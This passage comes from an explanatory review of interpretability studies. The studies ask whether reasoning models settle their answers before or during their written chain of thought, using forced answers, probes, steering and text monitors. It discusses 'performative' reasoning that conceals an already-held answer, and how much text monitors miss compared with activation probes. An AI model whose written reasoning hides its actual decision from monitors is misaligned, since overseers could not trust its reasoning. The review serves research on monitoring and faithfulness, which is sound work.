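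To test whether the models use these values, Kudo and colleagues also copied activations saved from one problem into the model's run on another, then checked whether it gave the first problem's answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, it often did when the activations came from the reasoning, but copying them from the problem statement had very little effect. The written reasoning was held fixed, so the problem statement could not affect the answer by changing what the model wrote. The experiment therefore shows that the model takes its answer from the reasoning when the reasoning is present. Kudo and colleagues explicitly leave aside how the problem shapes the reasoning.

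These results conflict less with the studies of early answers than the titles suggest, because the tasks differ. These models apparently couldn't solve the equations immediately, and their reasoning ended as soon as they reached the answer, so there was no later text to test. A model may be able to choose a tool or answer a factual question immediately, and Kudo and colleagues note that other probes have predicted answers before any reasoning when the questions need only facts or common sense. When Datta and colleagues tested mathematics, the forced answer changed in about 76% of queries. Scalena and colleagues kept only questions that the model got wrong without reasoning, and also found that the answer emerged partway through the reasoning.

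The methods also measure different things. A forced answer may be a guess that matches the final answer by chance, making the model seem to reach the answer earlier than it did. A linear probe can miss a value that the activations encode nonlinearly, so it may detect the answer too late. Running both methods on the same equations would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of method.

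### What an unchanged answer leaves open

Suppose we cut a model's reasoning at 30% and force an answer, and both there and at every later cut the model gives the same answer as it does after its full reasoning. The remaining 70% wasn't needed to produce that answer under forcing, but this doesn't show that the answer was already fixed at 30% and the rest was written for show.

Forcing produces an answer whether or not the model has settled on one. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, forced answers from the same unfinished reasoning with two different wordings. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% in the final third. Many early answers therefore depend on how the experimenter asks for them.

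A forced answer may change even after it has stayed the same for a while. On one problem, a model forced to answer every 64 tokens gave the same wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row, but reached the correct answer, 46, when allowed to continue. Mo and colleagues collected 1,500 chains of thought from this model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In 736 of them, the forced answers agreed for a while on an answer that the model later abandoned, and 84% of those chains ended with the correct answer. These cases don't contradict the findings of Datta and colleagues, who counted tokens after the last change in the forced answer, but we can identify that change only once the reasoning is complete.

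This also affects how we judge text that checks an answer. A check changes the answer only if it finds an error. If it finds one in every ten chains of thought, the other nine will seem to contain useless text, although the model had no way of knowing in advance which of the ten needed checking. Mo and colleagues simulated stopping the reasoning once twelve forced answers in a row agreed. In 216 cases, this cut the model off before it changed its answer:

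- In 155, it would have gone from a wrong answer to the right one.
- In 45, it would have exchanged one wrong answer for another.
- In 16, it would have gone from the right answer to a wrong one.

An unchanged answer also doesn't show that the model didn't use its reasoning in the normal run. As with the premise in language inference, a model may use text it doesn't need, and we have to edit the text instead of deleting it to find out. On all eight of Lanham and colleagues' tests, inserting a mistake changed answers more than cutting the reasoning did, which suggests that the difference between using text and needing it matters in practice.

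Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found that the reasoning given to two versions of Olmo 3, an open model, usually determined their answers, even on problems they could solve without it. The versions came from different stages of training. On 100 addition problems, the earlier version got 99% right without reasoning and the finished version 98%. On ten problems that both versions got right without reasoning, the earlier version reached a wrong answer when it reasoned. When Dalton gave this faulty reasoning back to both versions, the earlier one repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the finished one did so seven times.

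The same experiment shows that failed recovery can also mislead, because a wrong forced answer is weak evidence that the right one was unavailable. When Dalton cut the reasoning two-thirds of the way through, accuracy fell to 17–22%, then rose to 89–96% once the reasoning was complete. Dalton suggests that an unfinished calculation pulls the forced answer toward intermediate numbers, such as the sum of a single column.

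The unfinished text may also contain useful information that the model's forced answer doesn't reflect. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), a separate model read only the last 1,000 tokens of unfinished reasoning. Its answers were more accurate than the reasoning model's forced answers in 21 of 35 comparisons and less accurate in none.

A control can at least show whether forced answers depend on the content of the reasoning. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) replaced the unfinished reasoning with an equally long piece of reasoning from a different question. Accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points in both models they tested. It fell less with shuffled or random tokens, so part of the drop probably came from the other question's reasoning misleading the model, and random text may be the fairer baseline. Carlon and colleagues conclude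 that forced answers show which answer is available at a given point, but not when the model decided on it.

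## Reading the answer from activations before reasoning begins

Forced answering makes a model write an answer at a point where it would normally keep reasoning. A probe avoids this because it reads activations from an ordinary run. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations just before it began to reason.

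They tested five small models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length: two versions of Google's Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and three of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion). All four tasks have yes-or-no answers:

- **Anachronisms:** whether a sentence contains one, such as a man speaking into his iPhone at Iwo Jima.
- **Social chemistry:** whether an action, such as keeping things clean, is appropriate.
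- **Sports understanding:** whether a sentence such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible.
- **Logical deduction:** whether a statement fits a description, for example of the order of three books on a shelf.

Each prompt included four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The restricted view is the model's activations at the final colon. Cox and colleagues randomly assigned "yes" and "no" to options A and B, so a model's preference for one letter could not help the probe.

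### The difference-of-means probe

The probe needs only two averages. For each layer, Cox and colleagues averaged the activations over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

**w** = average activations before "yes" − average activations before "no".

They then scored the activations **x** for each new question by how closely they point in the direction of **w**:

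score = cos(**x**, **w**) = (**x** · **w**) / (|**x**| |**w**|).

If activations were only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) and (1, 1), then **w** would be (2, 0), and new activations of (4, 3) would score 0.8. Cox and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the probe recovered the answer. AUC is the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

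The table shows accuracy averaged over the five models, and the range of AUCs for each model's best layer. Each task had 500 training and 500 test questions.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.988–1.000 |
| Social chemistry | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.993–0.998 |
| Sports understanding | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.808–0.961 |
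| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.688–0.878 |

On anachronisms, the probes had an AUC above 0.99 for four of the five models. They did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped the models most. We would expect this if the models work out the answers to logic questions while reasoning but can answer the others before they start. If the probes did equally well on every task, we might suspect that they were picking up something unrelated to how the models reach their answers.

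This pattern is weaker than it first looks. Reasoning improved accuracy almost as much on sports (9.4 points) as on logic (9.7), yet the probes did much better on sports. The pattern reverses within logical deduction, where Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning and had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. The smaller model was right only 62% of the time and sampled its words partly at random, so its answers may have been hard to predict from any view. Rerunning the questions would test this explanation.

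Cox and colleagues also changed the reasoning on 50 correctly answered questions per model and task. On logical deduction, replacing the reasoning with "..." changed at most 20% of answers, so the models could often reach the same answer without it, even though the probes could not reliably predict that answer beforehand. On anachronisms, "..." changed 2–14% of answers, but reasoning edited to support the wrong answer changed 52–78%. So the reasoning could still change the answer even where the probe had predicted it almost perfectly.

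### Steering along the probe direction

To test whether the direction **w** affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote its response:

new activations = **x** + α**w**.

A positive α pushes toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". This is called steering. They took questions that the model had answered correctly and steered it toward the wrong answer, trying strengths of up to 20. They also steered by the same amount in random directions at right angles to **w**. This baseline helps to separate any effect specific to **w** from the damage that any large enough change can do to a model's reasoning.

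They report that steering along **w** flipped the answer in over 50% of cases and worked better than steering along random directions for every model and task. The comparison matters more than the 50%, since a model reduced to guessing would also change half of its yes-or-no answers. Flip rates for random directions did tend to level off around 50% as steering grew stronger. The advantage of **w** was clearest in the two largest models, which random changes affected less.

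This is good evidence that the direction can influence answers, but weaker evidence that the models settled their answers in advance. Cox and colleagues steered at every token after the prompt, including those in the final answer, so a direction that only made the word "yes" more likely at the end could also produce flips. Changing the activations only at the colon would be a more direct test. Kudo and colleagues came closer to this by copying activations from the problem statement alone, and the copying had little effect on the answers to their equations.

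Cox and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to judge the reasoning in cases where steering had produced a wrong answer. Some responses invented a premise and drew a valid conclusion from it, which the researchers call confabulation. One steered model, when asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate, equated it with whistleblowing and answered yes. Other responses gave true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. One correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

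To check the judge's consistency, Cox and colleagues had it classify 200 random cases again. The first time, it had classified them as follows:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| **All premises true** | 5 | 40 |
| **At least one premise false** | 47 | 108 |

The second set of labels matched the first in 81.5% of cases.

Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows the models could still reason, because the models wrote false premises that fit the wrong answer. They also argue that when the premises stay true and only the conclusion changes, steering must have changed the answer without going through the written reasoning. Both arguments are reasonable for the cases they describe. But in more than half of this sample, the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow from them. That looks more like general damage, and it became more common as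 the steering grew stronger. The 40 cases with true premises also fit the simpler explanation that steering changed the answer as the model wrote it.

### What the probe might be reading

A high AUC could mean that the probe detects an answer the model has already settled on, features of the question that later lead the model to its answer, or the correct answer. Analyzing the model's errors separately would help distinguish these possibilities, but Cox and colleagues did not do so and leave mistaken early answers to future work.

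Their published figures still rule out the last possibility for some tasks. Suppose a probe read the correct answer perfectly and nothing else. Its AUC for the model's answers would then be the average of two shares: how often the model is right when it answers "yes", and how often it is right when it answers "no". Qwen 2.5 1.5B was right on 67.2% of the anachronism questions. The lower share can't be above 67.2% and the other can't be above 100%, so the AUC could be at most 0.836. The actual AUC was 0.988, so the probe must have picked up something about the model's errors. (This assumes that few of those errors were responses that Cox and colleagues couldn't parse.)

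The same calculation rules out a pure correct-answer probe for all five models on anachronisms and social chemistry, three of the five on sports, and none on logical deduction.

On logic questions, a probe trained to predict a model's choice can predict the correct answer instead, as Kirin (2026) found in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its layers four times for each token, and trained a probe to predict which of three options it would choose. The probe used activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. On the model's 155 wrong answers, the probe picked the correct option 69.7% of the time and the model's choice only 17.4%. About 88% of the model's usable answers were correct, so a probe that always picked the correct option would still match most of the model's choices.

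A probe may compute the correct answer itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that simple probes trained to predict the correct answer could do so even when the model got the sum wrong. The paper notes that the probes may have learned to do the arithmetic from the numbers in the question, which the activations also contain.

A probe that reproduces the model's errors does not prove that the model had already settled on its answer either. If a model calls every sentence that mentions a gadget anachronistic, a probe that detects gadgets will reproduce the model's mistakes. A classifier trained to predict the model's answers from only the words of the question would show how much such cues explain.

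Cox and colleagues think that the probes read general concepts rather than something like "my answer is A". They converted each probe's direction into the words it makes most likely. For anachronisms, these included "impossible", and for social chemistry, "inappropriate" and "unacceptable", although many others were meaningless. They argue that such a concept can be called a "pre-committed answer" if an observer can infer the answer from it. This is a weaker claim than saying the model has already decided, because later reasoning can overturn an early impression that something is impossible.

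### Models trained to reason

Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering. The AUC was above 0.9 on anachronisms but considerably lower on the other tasks. Steering along **w** flipped hardly any more answers than steering along random directions, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that models trained this way mostly work out their answers while reasoning.

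Other reasoning models were easier to steer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool, such as a function that sets the volume. Linear probes on activations from before any reasoning predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. Steering along a difference of means flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions at the strongest settings, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the researchers steered toward or away from a call. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

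The reasoning often justified the new decision. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool was for setting the volume, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. After steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

The task may explain part of the difference from gpt-oss-20b. Datta and colleagues' forced answers also changed least on tool choice, and some prompts in one of the benchmarks may list no tools, which would give a probe an easy cue. The weak result of Cox and colleagues may also reflect how they steered rather than how reasoning models work. Esakkiraja and colleagues left gpt-oss-20b out of their steering tests because its architecture, which uses only some parts of the network for each token, requires a different technique.

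*Why2Speak* (2026) includes the text baseline needed for these comparisons. It studies a model that decides whether to intervene. When the model decided without reasoning, a probe on the prompt's activations predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text baseline. When the model reasoned first, the probe's AUC stayed close to the text baseline for most of the reasoning and reached 0.976 only after the reasoning ended. Whether a probe can read a decision early can therefore depend on whether the model reasons first.

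### Predicting whether the reasoning will succeed

A probe can also predict whether the model will answer correctly without predicting the answer itself. Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) did this in *Knowing Before Saying* for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three sets of mathematics questions. They trained a small neural network on the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. As a baseline, they trained a BERT classifier on the text of the same prompt. They balanced the data so that half of the model's answers were correct and guessing would score 50%.

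| Questions | Llama, text | Llama, activations | Mistral, text | Mistral, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 53.5% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| Chinese school exercises | 66.2% | 69.1% | 65.5% | 67.1% |
| Olympiad problems | 69.1% | 76.4% | 68.8% | 71.8% |

The probe on activations outperformed BERT in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 7.3 points. Afzal and colleagues conclude that activations hold information about intermediate calculations that BERT can't get from the text. The smaller differences are less reliable, because the results come from the layers that did best on the 1,000 test questions. Afzal and colleagues also limited responses to 512 tokens. Llama's responses to Olympiad problems averaged about 400 tokens, so some failures may have been unfinished solutions, in which case the probe was partly predicting length.

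BERT is also a fairly weak baseline. In Kirin's experiment, a probe predicted the model's success with an AUC of 0.758, and a classifier based on word and character counts reached 0.641. But DeBERTa, a stronger text model trained for the task, reached 0.770 from the same text. Much of what looked like hidden information was therefore available in the text to a stronger model.

Question difficulty is another possible explanation. On a second set of logic questions, Kirin's probe had an AUC of 0.683, while simple facts about the question, such as proof length, and the model's confidence in its words gave 0.681. To hold difficulty constant, Kirin compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, and the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. This comparison is impossible before reasoning begins, because every run on the same prompt starts from the same activations,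 so a probe at that point can only estimate how likely the model is to succeed on the question.

Such an estimate can still be specific to the model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on a model's own successes predicted its failures better than ratings of how hard people found the questions. With gpt-oss-20b set to low reasoning effort, a linear probe predicted success on mathematics questions with an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for a classifier based on word counts. At high effort, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUC fell to 0.64. More reasoning may make success depend on steps the model has not yet taken. But a nonlinear probe still reached 0.76, so some of the information may have remained in a form the linear probe could not use.

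## Three predictors reading the same unfinished reasoning

Probes and forced answers can both recover a model's final answer early, but someone reading the reasoning might be able to guess it just as early. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared all three approaches. They had two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, answer multiple-choice questions with four options. At each point in the reasoning, three predictors guessed which letter the model would finally choose:

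- A probe received the activations from one layer for every token up to that point.
- The target model itself had to answer immediately (forced answering).
- A monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the question, the options and the reasoning so far as text.

The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam, and mostly require recall. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident in an answer but keeps writing without revealing it. *Reasoning Theater*, a web summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, adds that the word does not imply deception.

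### Pooling over tokens

An ordinary linear probe reads the activations at a single token. Boppana and colleagues used an attention probe, which reads all the tokens so far and learns which ones to rely on:

1. It multiplies each token's activations by a set of learned weights to get a relevance score.
2. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. A token's share is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all tokens.
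3. It uses four more sets of weights to compute how strongly each token supports A, B, C and D, and averages this support according to the shares.

Suppose three tokens have relevance scores of 0, 0 and 3, which give them shares of about 0.045, 0.045 and 0.91. If only the third token supports option B, with a strength of 4, the total for B is about 3.6. A plain average would give about 1.3, and a linear probe applied to either of the other tokens would show no support for B.

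The design follows *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), where pooling made a large difference. A method that read many tokens beat single-token probes 19.6% of the time, but won only 8.7% of the time when the comparison included attention-pooled probes.

On MMLU, the attention probe recovered 87.98% of R1's final answers, averaged over all points in the reasoning. A linear probe recovered 31.85%, compared with about 28% from always guessing the most common letter. Boppana and colleagues think a single token is unlikely to encode the answer consistently throughout a long chain of thought. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that pooling helps because each token's activations contain only some of the information about the earlier text, in compressed and filtered form, and pooling can recover information that no single position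 retains.

The attention probe has five sets of weights and the linear probe has four, so the attention probe's greater size can hardly explain the difference. Tuning might explain some of it. Boppana and colleagues trained the linear probe with settings they had chosen for the attention probe, whose own accuracy ranged from 25.5% to 88.0% depending on the settings. They also required the linear probe to work at every token with the same weights, which is much harder than working only at the final colon of the prompt, as Cox and colleagues' probes had to.

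The 87.98% is also slightly optimistic, because it comes from the layer that scored best on the test questions. *Why2Speak* avoids this bias by choosing the layer using only the training data. The bias probably matters little here, because R1's answer was readable from about the 20th layer to the 60th.

### Easy and hard questions

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted most final answers from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor matched them only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at the start and improved together. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the models often have the answers to easy questions before they reason, but need the reasoning to work out the answers to hard ones.

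One MMLU question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B over 90% probability as soon as the prompt ended. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

Another question was about what the line "print tuple[0]" outputs in Python 3. The line prints the first item of a list of values in Python 2 but causes an error in Python 3, which requires parentheses. The probe initially predicted B, the answer for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1's text identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to C. Boppana and colleagues present this as genuine reasoning. The example also shows that R1 can still change its answer after the probe reaches 90% confidence.

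To summarize the curves, they define a performativity rate:

performativity rate = |slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the monitor's accuracy|.

They smooth the curves, calculate the slopes at every 5% of the reasoning, and average the differences. They also calculate the rate with forced answering instead of the probe.

| Target model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
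|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The average slope of a smooth curve is its total rise divided by its length, so the rate is roughly how much the gap between the two curves narrows. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% and the monitor's from 35% to 95%. The rises are 0.15 and 0.60, so the rate is 0.45. If the monitor's accuracy instead rose from 35% to 50%, the rate would be zero, even though the monitor stayed 45 points behind throughout. A low rate therefore means that the two improve by similar amounts, and we have to look at the curves themselves to see whether the text reveals as much as the activations.

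The contrast between easy and hard questions is much clearer for R1 than for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA-Diamond is more than half its rate on MMLU. GPT-OSS wrote fewer reasoning steps, which made its curves noisier.

Boppana and colleagues trained the probes only on MMLU and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, where average recovery was 67.8% for R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS. Poor transfer could make the answers to hard questions seem to emerge later than they do. It can't be the whole explanation, since forced answering needs no training and gives almost the same rate for R1. R1's final answers to hard questions were also partly predictable at the beginning of the reasoning, when at least one of the probe and the forced answer matched the final answer about 60% of the time. If each had been right only 25% of the time, that figure could have been at most 50%.

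*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* uses a different measure of when a model commits to an answer, and also finds that the text and the internal state often diverge. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, it reports that internal commitment and the appearance of the answer in the text agreed on an average of 61.9% of steps.

### Smaller models

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on four smaller models trained on R1's outputs. The probe's average recovery was 55.4% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64.5% for 7 billion, 71.8% for 14 billion and 73.4% for 32 billion, compared with 88.0% for R1. The gap between the probe and the monitor was also narrower in the smaller models, especially in the first half of the reasoning. This fits the comparison between easy and hard questions, because the same question is harder for a smaller model, which may need its reasoning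 to find the answer.

However, probes at most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model failed completely, and the 32-billion-parameter model's results also varied erratically between layers. Boppana and colleagues suspect that the probes' training was unstable, which may explain some of the difference from R1.

Forced answering behaved oddly in these two models too, losing accuracy in the second half of the reasoning even though more of the text was available. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the forced answer may have relied too heavily on whatever the model was calculating at that moment, as Dalton found with unfinished addition problems. The probe did not show the same drop, so a forced answer can be wrong even when the final answer can still be read from the activations.

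### Changes of direction in the text

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "actually" and appear to change course. To find out whether such moments reflect real uncertainty, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label every step in which the model backtracked, had a sudden realization or reconsidered something. They classed a response as highly confident if the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. This was true of 215 of R1's 522 MMLU responses and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514.

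| Events per 1,000 steps | R1, highly confident | R1, other | GPT-OSS, highly confident | GPT-OSS, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 15 | 33 | 43 | 68 |
| Realization | 4 | 9 | 2 | 12 |
| Backtracking | 1 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| All three | 20 | 45 | 53 | 96 |

These events were about twice as frequent per step when the probe was not highly confident. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the events reflect genuine uncertainty, and write in their abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. That wording is too strong, because R1's overall rate of 38 per 1,000 steps implies that about 15% of its events occurred in highly confident responses. The responses without high confidence also include some in which the probe was moderately confident throughout and its prediction never shifted much.

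The difficulty of the question could also explain the association. A hard question may lower the probe's confidence and make the model more likely to write "wait", even if no particular "wait" marks a change in the answer. The timing of events within each response is a better test. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the probe's top answer and checked whether a change of direction followed within ten steps.

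On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after a jump. GPT-OSS reconsidered after 59% of jumps, compared with 35% of windows without one. On GPQA-Diamond, R1 showed no such relationship, and GPT-OSS reconsidered less often after a jump. The results also varied substantially with the size of the jump and the number of steps allowed. Boppana and colleagues conclude that changes in the text do not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe.

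### Stopping the reasoning early

If a probe can read the answer early, a system could stop the model there and save the remaining tokens. This requires the probe to be well calibrated, so that when it is 90% confident, it is right about 90% of the time. R1's probes were close to well calibrated on both sets of questions, but GPT-OSS's probe was overconfident on GPQA-Diamond.

In Boppana and colleagues' simulation, the reasoning stops once the probe's confidence reaches a threshold, and the probe's prediction becomes the answer. Goodfire reports the following results for a threshold of 95%:

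| Questions | Tokens saved, R1 | Tokens saved, GPT-OSS | Share of original accuracy kept, R1 | Share of original accuracy kept, GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.7% | 61.3% | 96.7% | 94.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 26.1% | 100.8% | 98.2% |

Lowering the threshold to 80% for R1 on GPQA-Diamond saved 50% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. The apparent improvement to 100.8% of the original accuracy is a difference of about one question out of 157.

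Expressing accuracy as a share of the original makes the losses look small. If a model that normally gets 90% of questions right keeps 96.7% of that accuracy, it gets 87% right. Its errors rise by almost a third, from 10% to 13% of questions. In the Python example, a threshold of 90% would have stopped R1 at the wrong answer, shortly before it identified its mistake.

Accuracy here means agreement with the correct answer, so these results don't measure how often stopping early changed the model's answer. The savings show that much of the reasoning on MMLU adds little to average accuracy. Saving tokens this way doesn't always require a probe. Sarfati and colleagues had a model trained to forecast events answer before reasoning, then used those forced answers to decide which questions needed more reasoning. This saved 30–47% of the tokens without reducing accuracy.

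### The monitor's instructions

The performativity rate relies on the monitor to measure what the text reveals, but the monitor had a different task from the other two predictors. The probe and the forced answer always produced one of the four letters, while the monitor could also respond "N/A". Boppana and colleagues instructed the monitor not to solve the question, to treat discussion of an option as neutral, and to respond "N/A" rather than guess too early. They included these rules to stop it from answering from its own knowledge.

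An invented example shows how much this could change the monitor's accuracy on the same reasoning text. Suppose that early in the reasoning the monitor responds "N/A" on 70% of questions and is right on 90% of the rest. If an "N/A" counts as a miss, its accuracy is 27%. If it had to pick a letter at random instead of responding "N/A", its accuracy would rise to 44.5%. If it could use its own knowledge and matched the target model on 85% of the "N/A" questions, its accuracy would be 86.5%.

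The restriction makes sense for finding out when the text first indicates a conclusion, but the gap then reflects both what the text leaves out and what the monitor was told not to infer. Although the instructions were the same for MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, their effect doesn't cancel out when we compare the two. Forbidding the monitor to use its own knowledge hurts its predictions most on easy questions, where Boppana and colleagues found the large gap.

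The probe was also trained on thousands of the target model's answers, while the monitor had only its prompt. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues found that trained probes and even simple classifiers based on word frequencies often beat untrained monitors on tasks about chains of thought. Comparing the probe with a text classifier trained on the same labels would show how much of the gap comes from access to activations.

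### A predictor given only the question

Boppana and colleagues compared the attention probe with the linear probe and with an attention probe trained on random labels. Neither control predicts from the question and options alone.

The random-label probe recovered 28.24% of the final answers. Boppana and colleagues take this as evidence that their main probe reads out existing information instead of solving the task itself. But a probe trained on random labels learns nothing that helps on new questions, so it would score near chance whether or not the main probe solves the task. Random labels can help detect memorization, but only when the probe is tested on cases it saw in training.

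A predictor that sees only the question might do very well on MMLU. If R1 and another model were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree on at least 81% of questions. The attention probe averages 88%, which is not far above that. The comparison is even more direct at the end of the prompt, because R1's activations there depend only on the question and options.

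The probe trained on fewer than 5,000 questions and has too few weights to have learned history or law from them, so R1's activations must already distinguish the right option in some way. Forced answering confirms that R1 can often give its final answer immediately. As with Cox and colleagues' probes, we can't tell whether this one detects an answer R1 has settled on or a sense of which option looks correct. We also don't know how much an outside reader misses, since a reader who knows the subject could predict the answer without seeing any reasoning.

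The results on GPQA-Diamond are less open to this objection. A predictor that sees only the question makes the same guess at every point in the reasoning, so its accuracy stays constant. It could match a high starting accuracy, but not the steady rise in the accuracy of R1's probe. That rise must come from the reasoning.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how much a predictor can achieve without reading the reasoning. The task was to predict whether an attempt at a problem would succeed, and the predictor used only the share of the model's other attempts at that problem that had succeeded. On 192,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1, it reached an AUC of 0.873, within the range that other studies report for probes. Bulut explains this by splitting the AUC into two parts:

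overall AUC = λ × AUC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUC between problems.

Here λ is the share of success-failure pairs that come from the same problem. A predictor that depends only on the problem gives every attempt at it the same score, so its AUC within problems is exactly 0.5. If the data contain only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and the overall AUC can't show whether a probe has learned anything about the attempt itself. In Bulut's reconstruction of an earlier probe, which read just the first four tokens of a response, the AUC was 0.849 overall but 0.496 within problems.

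The same test would work for answer choices. An experimenter could run R1 many times on each question, keep the questions where its final answers differ, and check whether the probe predicts which answer each run will reach. The probe could do this only after the runs diverge in their reasoning.

Another way to separate the target model's answer from the correct one is to look only at questions the model got wrong. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) did this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using a similar attention probe on Qwen3-8B. On 102 such MMLU questions, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it was not just identifying the correct option. However, these figures include points after the final answer had already appeared in the reasoning, and an outsider might also choose the same wrong options.

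Han and colleagues also tried to read answers early from the 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, their probe recovered 29.4% of the final answers, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. The probe may have done poorly because it pooled only 64 tokens instead of all the text so far. A question-only predictor would help here too, because a score well above 29.4% would show that the probe had missed information available from the start.

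## Testing whether a probe reads the decision or the next word

A probe can match a model's final answer by reading the word the model is about to write. Models often name several candidate answers while they reason, and just before a name appears, the activations must contain the information needed to produce it. If that candidate is also the final answer, a probe that reads this information will be right whether or not the model has decided.

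Han and colleagues found signs of this in Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model, on DecisionDepth, a set of artificial logic puzzles with several candidate answers. Their probe recovered the model's answer 18.2% of the time, about chance, sixteen tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion. Recovery rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. A stored decision would presumably remain after the model wrote the answer, so the probe was probably reading mostly the upcoming word.

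When a probe can recover the answer only late, the result is ambiguous for the same reason. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model that had to decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Probe accuracy stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then exceeded 90%. The model may have worked out the answer at that moment, but it was also about to write it, so the probes may have been reading the next word.

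### Two probes at the same token

To separate the two signals, Han and colleagues looked for moments when the next word and the final answer differ. They used only chains of thought that ended in the correct answer. In each one, they found the first wrong candidate the model named before naming the right one, and took the activations at the token just before that wrong candidate. They trained one probe to predict the candidate about to be named and another of the same design to predict the final answer. They call this method emission-controlled probing.

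The two probes have different chance levels. With *K* candidates, guessing finds the final answer 1/*K* of the time. The next-named candidate is always a wrong one here, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right answer would already find it 1/(*K* − 1) of the time. The emission gap subtracts the average chance level from each accuracy:

emission gap = [accuracy for next-named candidate − average of 1/(*K* − 1)] − [accuracy for final answer − average of 1/*K*].

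For Qwen3.5-4B, this is (96.6 − 23.4) − (22.1 − 18.6), or about 70 percentage points.

| Model | Next-named candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Emission gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 69.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 57.5 points |

These results come from each model's chosen layer, which for Qwen3.5-4B is the last one. We would expect the next word to dominate there, because the model uses that layer to predict it. But the pattern was the same from layer 20 of 32 onward.

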